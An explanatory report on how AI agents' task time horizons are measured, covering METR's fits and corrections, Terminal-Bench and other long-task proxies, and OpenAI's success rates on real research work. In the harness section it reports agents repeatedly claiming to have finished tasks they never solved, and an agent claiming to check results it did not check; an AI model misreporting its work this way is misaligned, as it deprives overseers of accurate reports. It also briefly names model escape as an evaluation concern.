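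Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours. In METR's March analysis, removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks in AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

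Memorised answers could produce such a jump. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. These tasks are also optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at in general. METR's explanation, that a few tasks can swing the result, seems the most likely, but it gives little reason for confidence in the estimate.

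Adding more long tasks narrows the interval. On the old suite, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, and the January revision cut this ratio to 2.3. Narrowing it further gets expensive, though. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors says that error bars shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving them takes about four times as many tasks, and the new ones have to be hard enough for the model to fail some of them. The same author says METR spent over $150,000 on human baselines for the original paper.

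In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Gary Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart had by then reached sixteen hours, beyond which METR doesn't trust it. At that limit, a new model's position on the chart is good evidence that it can do long, well-specified software tasks, but doesn't reliably show how much longer a task would have to be before the model failed.

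### The March 2026 correction

Until March 3, 2026, METR's fit also mistakenly penalised steep slopes, by subtracting a term proportional to *β*² from the score for how well the curve matched the data. METR has since made the penalty so small that it has no practical effect.

The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, whose 50% point lies near the end of the suite, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty therefore lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. This is consistent with the figures for Opus 4.6, since the 12 hours on METR's page in March is about 17% less than the 14.5 hours Becker remembered. GPT-5's figures in the worked example predate the correction, so the penalty probably accounts for part of the gap between its 80% horizon and the constant-rate prediction.

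Shallow curves have another cause, which METR hasn't removed. The logistic curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail a very short task, but real agents occasionally do. A steep curve would make these failures extremely improbable, so the fit produces a flatter one. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

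METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. These changes all stay within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But most of the alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons, so METR's headline figures for the strongest models are probably somewhat high for the tasks in its suite.

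### From horizons to a doubling time

The doubling time comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of leading models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. For example, on the old suite, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5, released about 29 months later in August 2025, had one of 138 minutes. That is 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On the revised suite, where only the tasks and the software that ran them changed, the same two models have horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, which makes 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months.

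METR's own fits use many more models but show the same sensitivity:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR did not rerun the oldest models on the revised suite and used their old estimates in both fits. All of the revised figures predate the March correction. Lowering the newest horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the rate since 2023, so the correction alone can't explain why growth looks faster in recent years.

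Press accounts often mix these figures up. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, but METR reported about seven months. Four months is close to the doubling time since 2023 on the revised suite.

According to Newsroom America, the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used longer tasks, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This matters because the tasks behind the earlier chart had been running out just as growth seemed to speed up, and Lee had warned in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

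A good fit to past data doesn't show that the trend will continue. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic growth for models released up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. However, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four plausible growth curves to the revised data, and they match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. Marcus makes a similar point with the example of a baby that doubles its weight in its first four months but won't keep doing so. In response to the suggestion that growth will eventually level off, METR says that it has seen no slowdown and that small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. This is a fair reason not to publish a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

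### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

The logistic curve treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question (here, a task) and the ability of each pupil (here, an AI model) from the same set of answers. They estimated the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data, requiring only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

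Difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range of task lengths, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task was barely harder for AI models than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check whether the bend was real, they repeatedly fitted their curves to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. They scored the predictions on twelve measures, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both bent curves did better than a straight line on all twelve. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the straight and bent curves nearly coincide, so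 the result doesn't imply that METR's recent horizons are wrong.

This changes how one should read the trend. The flat stretch covers almost four doublings, and leading models crossed it between 2023 and 2025, within the period that METR's faster growth estimates cover. Yet when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into hours, the rescaled points lay almost exactly on METR's published ones. METR's chart therefore seems to track general ability on these tasks rather well, but the conversion of that ability into hours is less reliable.

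Their reanalysis assumes that the tasks resemble real work and that the human times are right, so it can't answer critics such as Witkin on those points. It also depends on human time being a good predictor of difficulty, which it is overall for METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that it was a much weaker predictor in METR's own tests of video understanding and in a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, an evaluator can still compute a time horizon, but it is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do.

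Time horizons are hardest to estimate beyond the range of the current data. METR's revised suite has no task longer than about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate after that. If 100-hour tasks are mostly more of the same work, models could master them quickly, but if they require planning that shorter tasks don't, progress could stall there. A developer who extends today's curve to a threshold of several weeks has to guess which is true.

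### When the human times are wrong

When fitting the curve, METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it may come from one or two people or from an estimate. In a reanalysis published on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons and the doubling time.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Random errors widened their confidence intervals by only 14%, because such errors partly cancel across many tasks. But if METR's baseliners were all faster or slower than the right comparison group, by about as much as individual baseliners differ from one another, this systematic error would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting any other source of error.

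An error of this size is plausible given METR's own figures. METR estimates that 80% of individual baseline times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimated times are within a factor of four. It also expects most time estimates for the longest tasks to be too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Its adjustment for noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. Counting failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did in a separate step, raises horizons.

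A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the rate since 2023. That is precise enough for forecasting when agents will reach a given ability, but not for a developer that must decide this week whether a model has crossed a 16-hour threshold, because the plausible values lie on both sides of it.

If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the resulting error would grow with task length and the doubling time would not be robust. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for the records. AI tools wrote practically all of his code, but he has published it, so others can check it.

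### The 50% bar

Marcus's main complaint about the chart is that its 50% success threshold is arbitrary and low. He regards unreliability as the central problem of generative AI, and a chart based on that threshold leaves it out. He also rejects the claim that Mythos had "broken" the chart, arguing that plenty of METR's tasks remain difficult if the required success rate is 80% or 95%.

The 50% point has a statistical advantage because it lies in the middle of the curve, where a suite with enough hard tasks produces both passes and failures. That advantage doesn't make a 50% success rate good enough for any particular use.

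The 80% series answers part of the complaint by showing that the growth does not come from the low 50% bar. Marcus himself observes that it has the same general shape as the 50% series at a much lower level, and Witkin, who distrusts the whole benchmark, agrees that the rate of improvement is similar. Naam says the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours with Mythos Preview, which is longer than GPT-5's 50% horizon on the revised suite. By these figures, tasks that the best model of August 2025 could do half the time were ones the best models could do 80% of the time less than a year later.

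Marcus has a stronger case on higher reliability. METR expects 95% and 99% horizons to follow a similar trend, but it hasn't measured them. On GPT-5's fitted curve, the 99% horizon is about eight doublings below the 50% horizon. If that trend holds, at one doubling every 131 days, 99% reliability would arrive nearly three years after 50% on tasks of the same length. With a constant failure rate, the delay would be a little over two years. Even the 80% series is uncertain. METR found that other reasonable curves could double its values, while Moss claims in the full title of his post that they are off by an order of magnitude.

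Which success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. If an attacker can discard failed attempts, a model that succeeds one time in five may already be dangerous, so the 50% horizon is too strict. An agent that gets only one attempt needs a success rate much closer to Marcus's standard. A developer considering both threats needs the horizon at several success rates, preferably from a curve flexible enough to estimate each horizon separately.

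*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that fixed success rates can make models look worse than they are, because people fail long tasks too and may not reach the fixed rate themselves. If skilled people completed 90% of one-hour tasks but only 30% of 100-hour tasks, an agent would need to be far better than they are to have a 100-hour horizon. The essay proposes comparing agents' success rates with people's at each task length. In a comment under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the same writer maintains that METR's fixed rate probably understates progress towards human level, but accepts that METR needs better human baselines. With a stronger human baseline, the projected date for reaching human level moved from early to late 2026.

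METR's data can't support this comparison well, although it is attractive in principle. The baseliners' failures partly reflect their patience and pay, so a 30% success rate among them wouldn't mean that a determined employee with colleagues to ask and an extra week would fail 70% of the time.

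## Choosing proxy benchmarks when long tasks are missing

The longest task in METR's suite takes a person about 30 hours. An evaluator who needs to know whether an agent could work alone for several weeks therefore has to infer this from a proxy benchmark, a test of something easier to measure. Failing short tasks is evidence that an agent would also fail long tasks that need the same skills, but passing them doesn't establish that it could do the long ones.

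### From short tasks to long ones

One agent failed in an informative way on the first version of Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. The agent had to fit two peaks in a light spectrum. The file gave wavelengths, but the agent looked for the peaks at positions expressed in a different unit. The fit produced nonsense, including negative amplitudes, and the agent didn't notice even though it claimed to be checking its results. This agent almost certainly couldn't have run a month-long research project, because it would have had to check its own results hundreds of times.

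This inference holds only if the long task requires the skill that the short one tests, since otherwise the agent might work around its weakness, and if the agent failed the short task through its own fault rather than the test's. The second condition fails surprisingly often. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which its developers released in November 2025 as "a harder, better verified version", had 89 tasks. Six months later, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of them. In one task, the instructions called for one database language and the tests expected another. Nine tasks relied on outside material that had since changed, and eight gave agents too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code improved by 12.1%, and every task was solved by at least one agent. Anyone who had cited the unsolved tasks as evidence of agents' limits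 would have relied partly on broken tests.

Success on short tasks is weak evidence of success on long ones, because long tasks add difficulties of their own. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared failures on its 46 long tasks with those on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where most attempts end within 20 minutes. On the short tasks, agents often failed by disobeying the instructions, repeating steps or not recognising when to stop. On the long tasks, 79% of the unsuccessful runs hit the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working. The agents in these runs took many correct actions but didn't turn them into a finished result in time.

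A time limit can produce this pattern without any special weakness at long tasks, since a slow model can run out of time without making a mistake. But most of the timed-out runs weren't close to finishing. Each model's timed-out runs averaged between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1. In 14 of the 124 runs that agents ended themselves, the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75, treating the task as finished. Seven models did this on the same legal task, with about 20 minutes left. The models may all have overlooked the same requirement, or the task's hidden checks may require something that the instructions don't make clear.

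### How saturation removes the evidence

When a model passes nearly every short task, an evaluator has too few failures to argue that the model is incapable of long ones. The high score also gives very little information about how long a task the model could manage.

Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right with the same independent probability, and that one mistake ruins the result:

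| Success rate per step | Score on a one-step test | Success over 40 steps | Success over 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.5% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 99% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 96% | 67% |

Scores of 90% and 99% both look high on the short test, but over 40 steps the agent with 90% almost always fails, while the agent with 99% succeeds two times in three. To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, an agent must cut its error rate to about a tenth.

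Even a perfect score on 100 one-step tasks is compatible with a success rate of anywhere from about 30% to 100% on 40-step tasks. An agent that gets 3% of steps wrong has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 one-step tasks, but it would complete only 30% of the 40-step tasks.

By October 1, 2026, the top models' scores on Terminal-Bench were nearly the same. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64%, GPT-6 Astra at 87.27% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.77%. Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points, so fewer than two tasks separated first place from third. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

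A harder test can reveal differences between models that saturation hid. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 83.8% and 78.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 33.8% and 21.1% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, widening the gap from 4.9 to 12.7 points. Rankings can also change. xAI's Grok 4.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on the older version but 3.3 points lower on the newer one.

New tests may not stay hard for long. When Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of 70 tasks from scientists' own research, was released, the best model solved 30.0% of them. Later in 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported a score of 74.6% for Claude Mythos 5.2. A safety argument that relied on the tasks unsolved at release would have lost most of its support before the end of the year.

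### When one mistake doesn't ruin the run

The table above, like the constant-failure-rate curve, assumes that every error is fatal. To allow for repairs, let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *r* the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do lasting harm. The chance of completing *n* steps becomes

(1 − *e* × (1 − *r*))^*n*.

An agent that gets 10% of steps wrong but repairs 90% of those errors has an effective error rate of 1%. Over 40 steps, it succeeds 67% of the time, compared with 1.5% in the table. A short test that ends at the first wrong answer would not measure this ability to repair errors. Repairs also take time, so some of the runs they save would still count as failures under a tight time limit.

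Independence can fail for reasons other than repair. If an agent gets every step right on half of all tasks and 80% of steps right on the rest, its average is again 90% per step. But it completes about 50% of 40-step tasks, because it finishes the half it gets right and almost none of the rest. Errors can also become more likely as a run goes on. An agent that is 99% reliable per step for its first ten steps and 95% reliable afterwards would complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 19% of 40-step tasks.

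In these examples, the estimate can be too high or too low, so raising a short test's score to the power of the number of steps doesn't reliably predict the score on a long test. Measuring what happens after something goes wrong is better. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the time limit to three hours and scored each run every 30 minutes. The average score rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end. Even with the successful runs removed, every model had a higher average at three hours than at one.

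That suggests the first serious mistake doesn't end all progress, but it doesn't prove that agents recover, because an agent can earn points on one part of a task while another part stays broken. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 lower than it had been at the 30-minute or 60-minute check. Most of these runs involved games or puzzles, where a later move can destroy earlier gains.

### What different tests make long

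A task can be long because the agent runs for a long time, because a person would need to do a lot of work to complete it, or because it requires a long chain of decisions that depend on one another. Vending-Bench, which simulates a vending business, is long mostly because of the agent's run, so it is a better proxy for an agent's ability to stay coherent than for its ability to solve hard problems.

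Terminal-Bench 3.0 made the tasks harder and more varied. Its 74 tasks include chip designs, formal proofs and business decisions, and agents have access to the internet. Version 4.0 gave every task the same eight-hour limit, and with that limit leading models rarely or never ran out of time. It also removed eight tasks and fixed 19. Two of the removed tasks were saturated, which Terminal-Bench defines as every model in the latest generation solving the task five times out of five.

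Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for distinguishing models but makes scores harder to compare over time. An agent that had solved 30 of 74 tasks would fall from 40.5% to 38.9% if the developers removed two of the tasks it had solved, even though it had not become worse. The developers therefore number versions to show whether a change requires running the agents again, as a change to the tasks does, or only regrading the old runs, as a change to the scoring does.

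Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench makes the chain of dependent work long. Many of its tasks start with a complete but deliberately broken project, such as a program that finds heatwaves in climate data, and the agent has to find and repair the faults. In one professional task, the agent acts as a lawyer through 70 stages involving about 600 documents. Agents used 9.8 million tokens per task on average. Li and colleagues gave partial credit with the formula

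*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ),

where each *r* is the score on one part of the task, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is that part's weight. Most of the weight falls on hidden cases that are harder than the visible examples, so an agent can't get far by fitting its program to what it sees. A run counts as a pass if *R* is at least 0.95.

Grok 4.5 passed 13 of the 46 tasks, or 28.3%, and its predecessor Grok 4.20 passed none. Across all 17 models, only 50 of 782 runs passed, while another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95 and 241 scored close to zero. The pass rate could rise quickly because those 90 runs nearly passed.

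Version 2.0 has 77 tasks, including 30 of a new kind that the researchers could produce more systematically. For each of these, they run a working scientific program on various inputs and show the agent six examples of its behavior. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way on three hidden cases. Making such a task takes less work than designing a whole project by hand, but the new tasks were also much easier for the best model, GPT-6 Astra, which passed 24 of the 30 and only 13 of the other 47. Its overall score of 48.1% combines 80% on the new tasks with 28% on the rest.

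ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has the longest tasks. Its 134 tasks would each take an expert an estimated 57.2 hours on average, and up to 320 hours. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours, and can submit their work to a judge during the run and use the response to improve it. The benchmark tracks the best score so far throughout the run.

| Test | Length | Scoring | Latest result found | What it leaves out |
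|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 tasks, with most attempts under 20 minutes on version 2.0 | Pass or fail | 87.6% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Work lasting hours |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 | 74 tasks, later 66, with up to 8 hours each in version 4.0 | Pass or fail | 34.4% on version 3.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Work lasting more than a day |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 tasks, 90-minute limit | Partial credit, pass at 0.95 | 28.3% (Grok 4.5) | What slow agents could do with more time |
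| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77 tasks, 3-hour limit | Partial credit, pass at 0.95 | 48.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | Deciding without help when the work is finished |
| EdgeBench | 134 tasks, at least 12 hours of running time, 57.2 expert hours on average | Best score so far | Learning speed doubles about every three months | Tasks that depend mainly on vision, and work without a judge's feedback |

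None of these results is a time horizon, because an agent that earns half the points on 57-hour tasks may be unable to finish any of them.

### Time limits and help from the harness

A model's score can change a lot between versions of the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol passed seven of the 46 tasks in the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and 14 of the 47 in version 2.0, which kept those 46 tasks and added one. Between the two measurements, Li and colleagues doubled the time limit and repaired faults in the tasks and the harness.

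They had also changed the harness to check an agent's claim that it has finished and, if the claim is false, make the agent continue. This helps a great deal with the false finishes seen in the first version. GPT-6 Astra made its first claim after a median of seven minutes, and on tasks it never solved, it claimed success 24 times on average. Across all models, 92% of such claims came from runs that never passed. An agent working alone for a week would have nobody to tell it that it wasn't done, so these scores probably overstate how well it would do. The effect of each change is unknown because nobody has run the model with only one of them in place.

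The length of the limit affects rankings as well. Of all the successes in version 2.0, 42% came after the first hour. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. This model takes 141 seconds per step, compared with 23 for the fastest, but needs fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a task. Faster computers would raise its score without making it any more capable. (Tencent researchers also led the work on the benchmark, though they report the one-hour ranking themselves.)

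Each hour of a run also costs more than the last, because the agent's history keeps growing. The third hour accounted for 51% of the estimated cost but only 21% of the successes, so each success in that hour cost about eight times as much as one in the first. Running GPT-6 Astra on all 77 tasks cost an estimated $30,581. These estimates ignore the discounts developers give for resending the same text, so the true cost ratio between the third and first hours is probably lower. Even so, an evaluator with a fixed budget has a strong reason to stop runs early, although short runs are the least informative about long-range autonomy.

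One way to save money is to run long tasks for part of their length and predict the rest. *EdgeBench* found that the average score over time closely follows the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time the agent has spent on the task, *S*max is the score it would approach with unlimited time, *t*mid is the time at which it reaches half of *S*max, and *β* sets how sharply the score rises. For example, if *S*max is 60 points, *t*mid is two hours and *β* = 1, the score would be 30 after two hours, 51 after twelve and 58 after 72. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average scores up to 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point.

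This result is useful for averages, but 12 hours is less than twice 6.5. The longest runs, at 72 hours, covered only 18 tasks and two models. Individual tasks didn't follow the smooth curve, and some agents made no progress for hours before a sudden breakthrough. A developer worried about one feat, such as a model escaping from its computers, can't assume that the agent will follow the average.

*EdgeBench* also found that one continuous run did better than several fresh starts. Agents evidently benefited from their accumulated experience, a benefit that a test made of short, separate attempts can't measure.

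### From a capability index to a time horizon

An evaluator can also combine many benchmarks into one score and convert that score into a time horizon. The usual starting point is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure of ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had measured, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. In symbols,

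*h* = *h*₀ × 2^((*E* − *E*₀)/5),

where *h*₀ and *E*₀ are the horizon and index score of a model that METR has measured, and *E* is the score of the new model.

The conversion is attractive because an index score is available soon after a model's release, while a direct measurement needs long tasks that may not exist. It gives a reasonable estimate as long as the new model is close to the measured ones, but people most want to use it for models that are too strong for METR's suite.

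The table shows how fast the uncertainty grows. It starts from the four-hour horizon that Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview at 80% success and shows what would happen if the true exchange rate were four or six points per doubling. These two rates are illustrative, not published error bars.

| Index points above the starting model | 4 points per doubling | 5 points per doubling | 6 points per doubling |
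|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 hours | 8 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 15 | 54 hours | 32 hours | 23 hours |
| 30 | 724 hours | 256 hours | 128 hours |

Five points away, the choice barely matters. At 30 points, the estimates range from about three working weeks to eighteen.

All three columns also rely on the exchange rate staying constant, but there are two reasons to doubt that it does. First, the index rises when a model improves on any of its component benchmarks. If a new model gains ten points mainly by improving at mathematics, its horizon on long software projects may hardly change. Second, the rule comes from models released over several years, during which almost every measure of AI ability rose. Two measures that both rise over time will be correlated even if they are otherwise only weakly related. A stricter test would check whether, among models released at about the same time, those with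 higher index scores also have longer horizons.

Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based it on Anthropic's internal version of the index, but the rule was fitted to Epoch's scale and applies to Anthropic's only if a point means the same on both. METR's data can't confirm the estimate either, because it lies at or beyond the end of METR's suite. Naam argues that the estimate is far too high for real research work, but it could still be right for well-specified test tasks like those used to build the rule.

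An evaluator can check a converted horizon without measuring it directly. Suppose the conversion gives a model an 80% horizon of 32 hours. The evaluator could build ten tasks of about that length and run the model on each. A model with an 80% chance of success on each task would have less than a 1% chance of failing six or more of the ten. Six failures would be strong evidence that the conversion overestimated the horizon, if the tasks worked and the estimates of their length were about right. Building ten long tasks takes a lot of work, but much less than building a suite with enough tasks at every length to fit a curve.

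### Questions to ask of a proxy

An evaluator should ask how much headroom is left and on which tasks, because the overall score can mislead. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, every model failed the same 24 of the 77 tasks, and half of these involved finding and repairing faults in an existing analysis. On eight of the repair tasks, no model scored above 0.2. An evaluator who wants evidence of what agents can't yet do should look at those tasks first and check that a person can solve them. A reference solution shows that a solution exists, but not that someone with only the instructions could find it.

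Contamination affects inferences from success and from failure differently. *The Horizon Gap* cites studies of SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects, in which a substantial share of reported successes came from weak tests or from answers that had leaked into training data. Such successes are little evidence of a model's ability. Failure, however, is stronger evidence of a model's limits if the model had already seen the answers. Leaks limit inferences from failure mainly by helping models pass the benchmark sooner, which leaves fewer failures to use as evidence.

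Evaluators have several ways to limit contamination. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, Terminal-Bench marks its public data with a distinctive string of characters, which developers can use to filter the data out of training. This works only if developers apply the filter. *EdgeBench* has released 51 of its 134 tasks and kept the others private. If a future model does much better on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, the gap would suggest contamination.

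It is harder to tell whether the proxy and the target improve for the same reasons. An agent that gets better at finding its own mistakes should do better on both a three-hour test and a three-week project. Faster responses help it finish the test within the time limit but may not affect whether the project succeeds. The harness can also have a large enough effect to outweigh all the others, as in the ARC-AGI-3 results.

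Training on tasks like those in a proxy can weaken the connection between proxy scores and performance on other long tasks. *T1* (2026), a paper by some of the researchers behind Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, describes training a model specifically for terminal work. The model's average score on that benchmark rose from 18.9 to 27.9 out of 100. It also improved from 20.0% to 38.0% on a separate test, Terminal-Bench Hard, so it hadn't only learned the quirks of one benchmark. But both tests use a terminal, so the gains don't show whether the model became better at long work elsewhere. If developers train on a proxy, an evaluator needs a second, quite different test to see whether the improvement carries over.

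Even without such training, a high score may not show that an agent can handle routine work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers actually do.

Finally, an evaluator should check whether tests of supposedly the same ability give conflicting results. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench 3.0 both consist of difficult computer work in a terminal. Grok 4.5 passed 28.3% of the tasks in the first, compared with 15.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on the second, 34.4% to 17.8%. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the two models used the same simple harness and had 90 minutes. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, each ran in a commercial coding product, Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol and Cursor for Grok 4.5. The harness, the time limit or the choice of tasks may explain the reversal. Until someone runs both models on both tests under the same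 conditions, neither test is a good basis for saying which model could work alone for longer.

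## Checking test results against real work

When benchmarks disagree, researchers can also check them against how well agents do work that people need done. AI developers have begun publishing figures on this for their own researchers, who now delegate a lot of work to agents. Agents' time horizons look much shorter on this work than on benchmarks, though some of the gap comes from measuring the two differently.

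### Measuring success on real assignments

To compare real work with a time horizon, an evaluator needs to know how long each assignment in a sample would take a person, whether the agent succeeded, and whether anyone helped. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes one way to collect this information. It covers most of the coding-agent use in the company's research organisation, including use by people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

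A sample of real use contains only the tasks people chose to delegate. Researchers rarely give an agent a task they expect it to fail, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. The success rate on delegated tasks therefore probably overstates how well agents would do on research as a whole. An evaluator could reduce this bias by asking researchers to delegate a few randomly chosen tasks that they would otherwise have done themselves.

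OpenAI sorts assignments into bands by the estimated time a person would need. Nobody does the same assignments by hand for comparison, so these estimates are rougher than METR's measured baselines. Ideally, the estimator sees the assignment but not the agent's run, because detours in the run can make a simple job look long.

To judge success, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts sessions by outcome. It excluded tasks whose outcome it could not establish. If agents succeed on 46% of the tasks with known outcomes but 30% of all tasks have uncertain outcomes, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Tasks with a clear outcome may also be tidier than the rest, in which case data from real work would partly share the benchmarks' bias towards work that is easy to check.

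Human help is the hardest of these to interpret. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one intervention. Suppose agents succeed on 50 of 100 tasks, 30 of them with help. The success rate is 50% if the helped tasks count as successes and 20% if they don't. The 20% is more comparable to a time horizon, since nobody helps an agent during METR's tests. But people also step in because they are impatient or have changed their minds, so agents would have completed some of the 30 tasks anyway. Their success rate without help would probably be between 20% and 50%.

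### Results at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published new figures on November 18, in a second post titled *Research acceleration* (2026). These count only success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The November figures use an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so they don't simply extend the September series.

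METR's logistic curve can turn these rates into rough time horizons. If every task's length is the geometric midpoint of its band (about 2.8 or 5.7 hours), the October figures give a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. METR's first estimates for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. By this crude measure, agents doing OpenAI's real research work in October 2026 did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, a leading model had done on METR's tests 14 months earlier.

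Success also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI estimates that success rates from August to October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure, and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, gives the figures for technical questions and environments.

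| Type of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Some of this spread may come from task length, if answering questions tends to take less time than writing serving code. But a single time horizon for "AI research" would hide a threefold difference between types of work, and research projects need several types. Suppose an agent had to monitor a run, build infrastructure, build an environment and write serving code. At these success rates, and if the results were independent, it would complete all four unaided about 2.5% of the time. That calculation is too simple, because the stages share causes of failure and an agent may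 get a second try, but it shows why the weakest types of work matter most to anyone worried about full automation.

The success rates may also be somewhat too high. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment. A classifier that reads only the session will probably miss a mistake that surfaces a week later.

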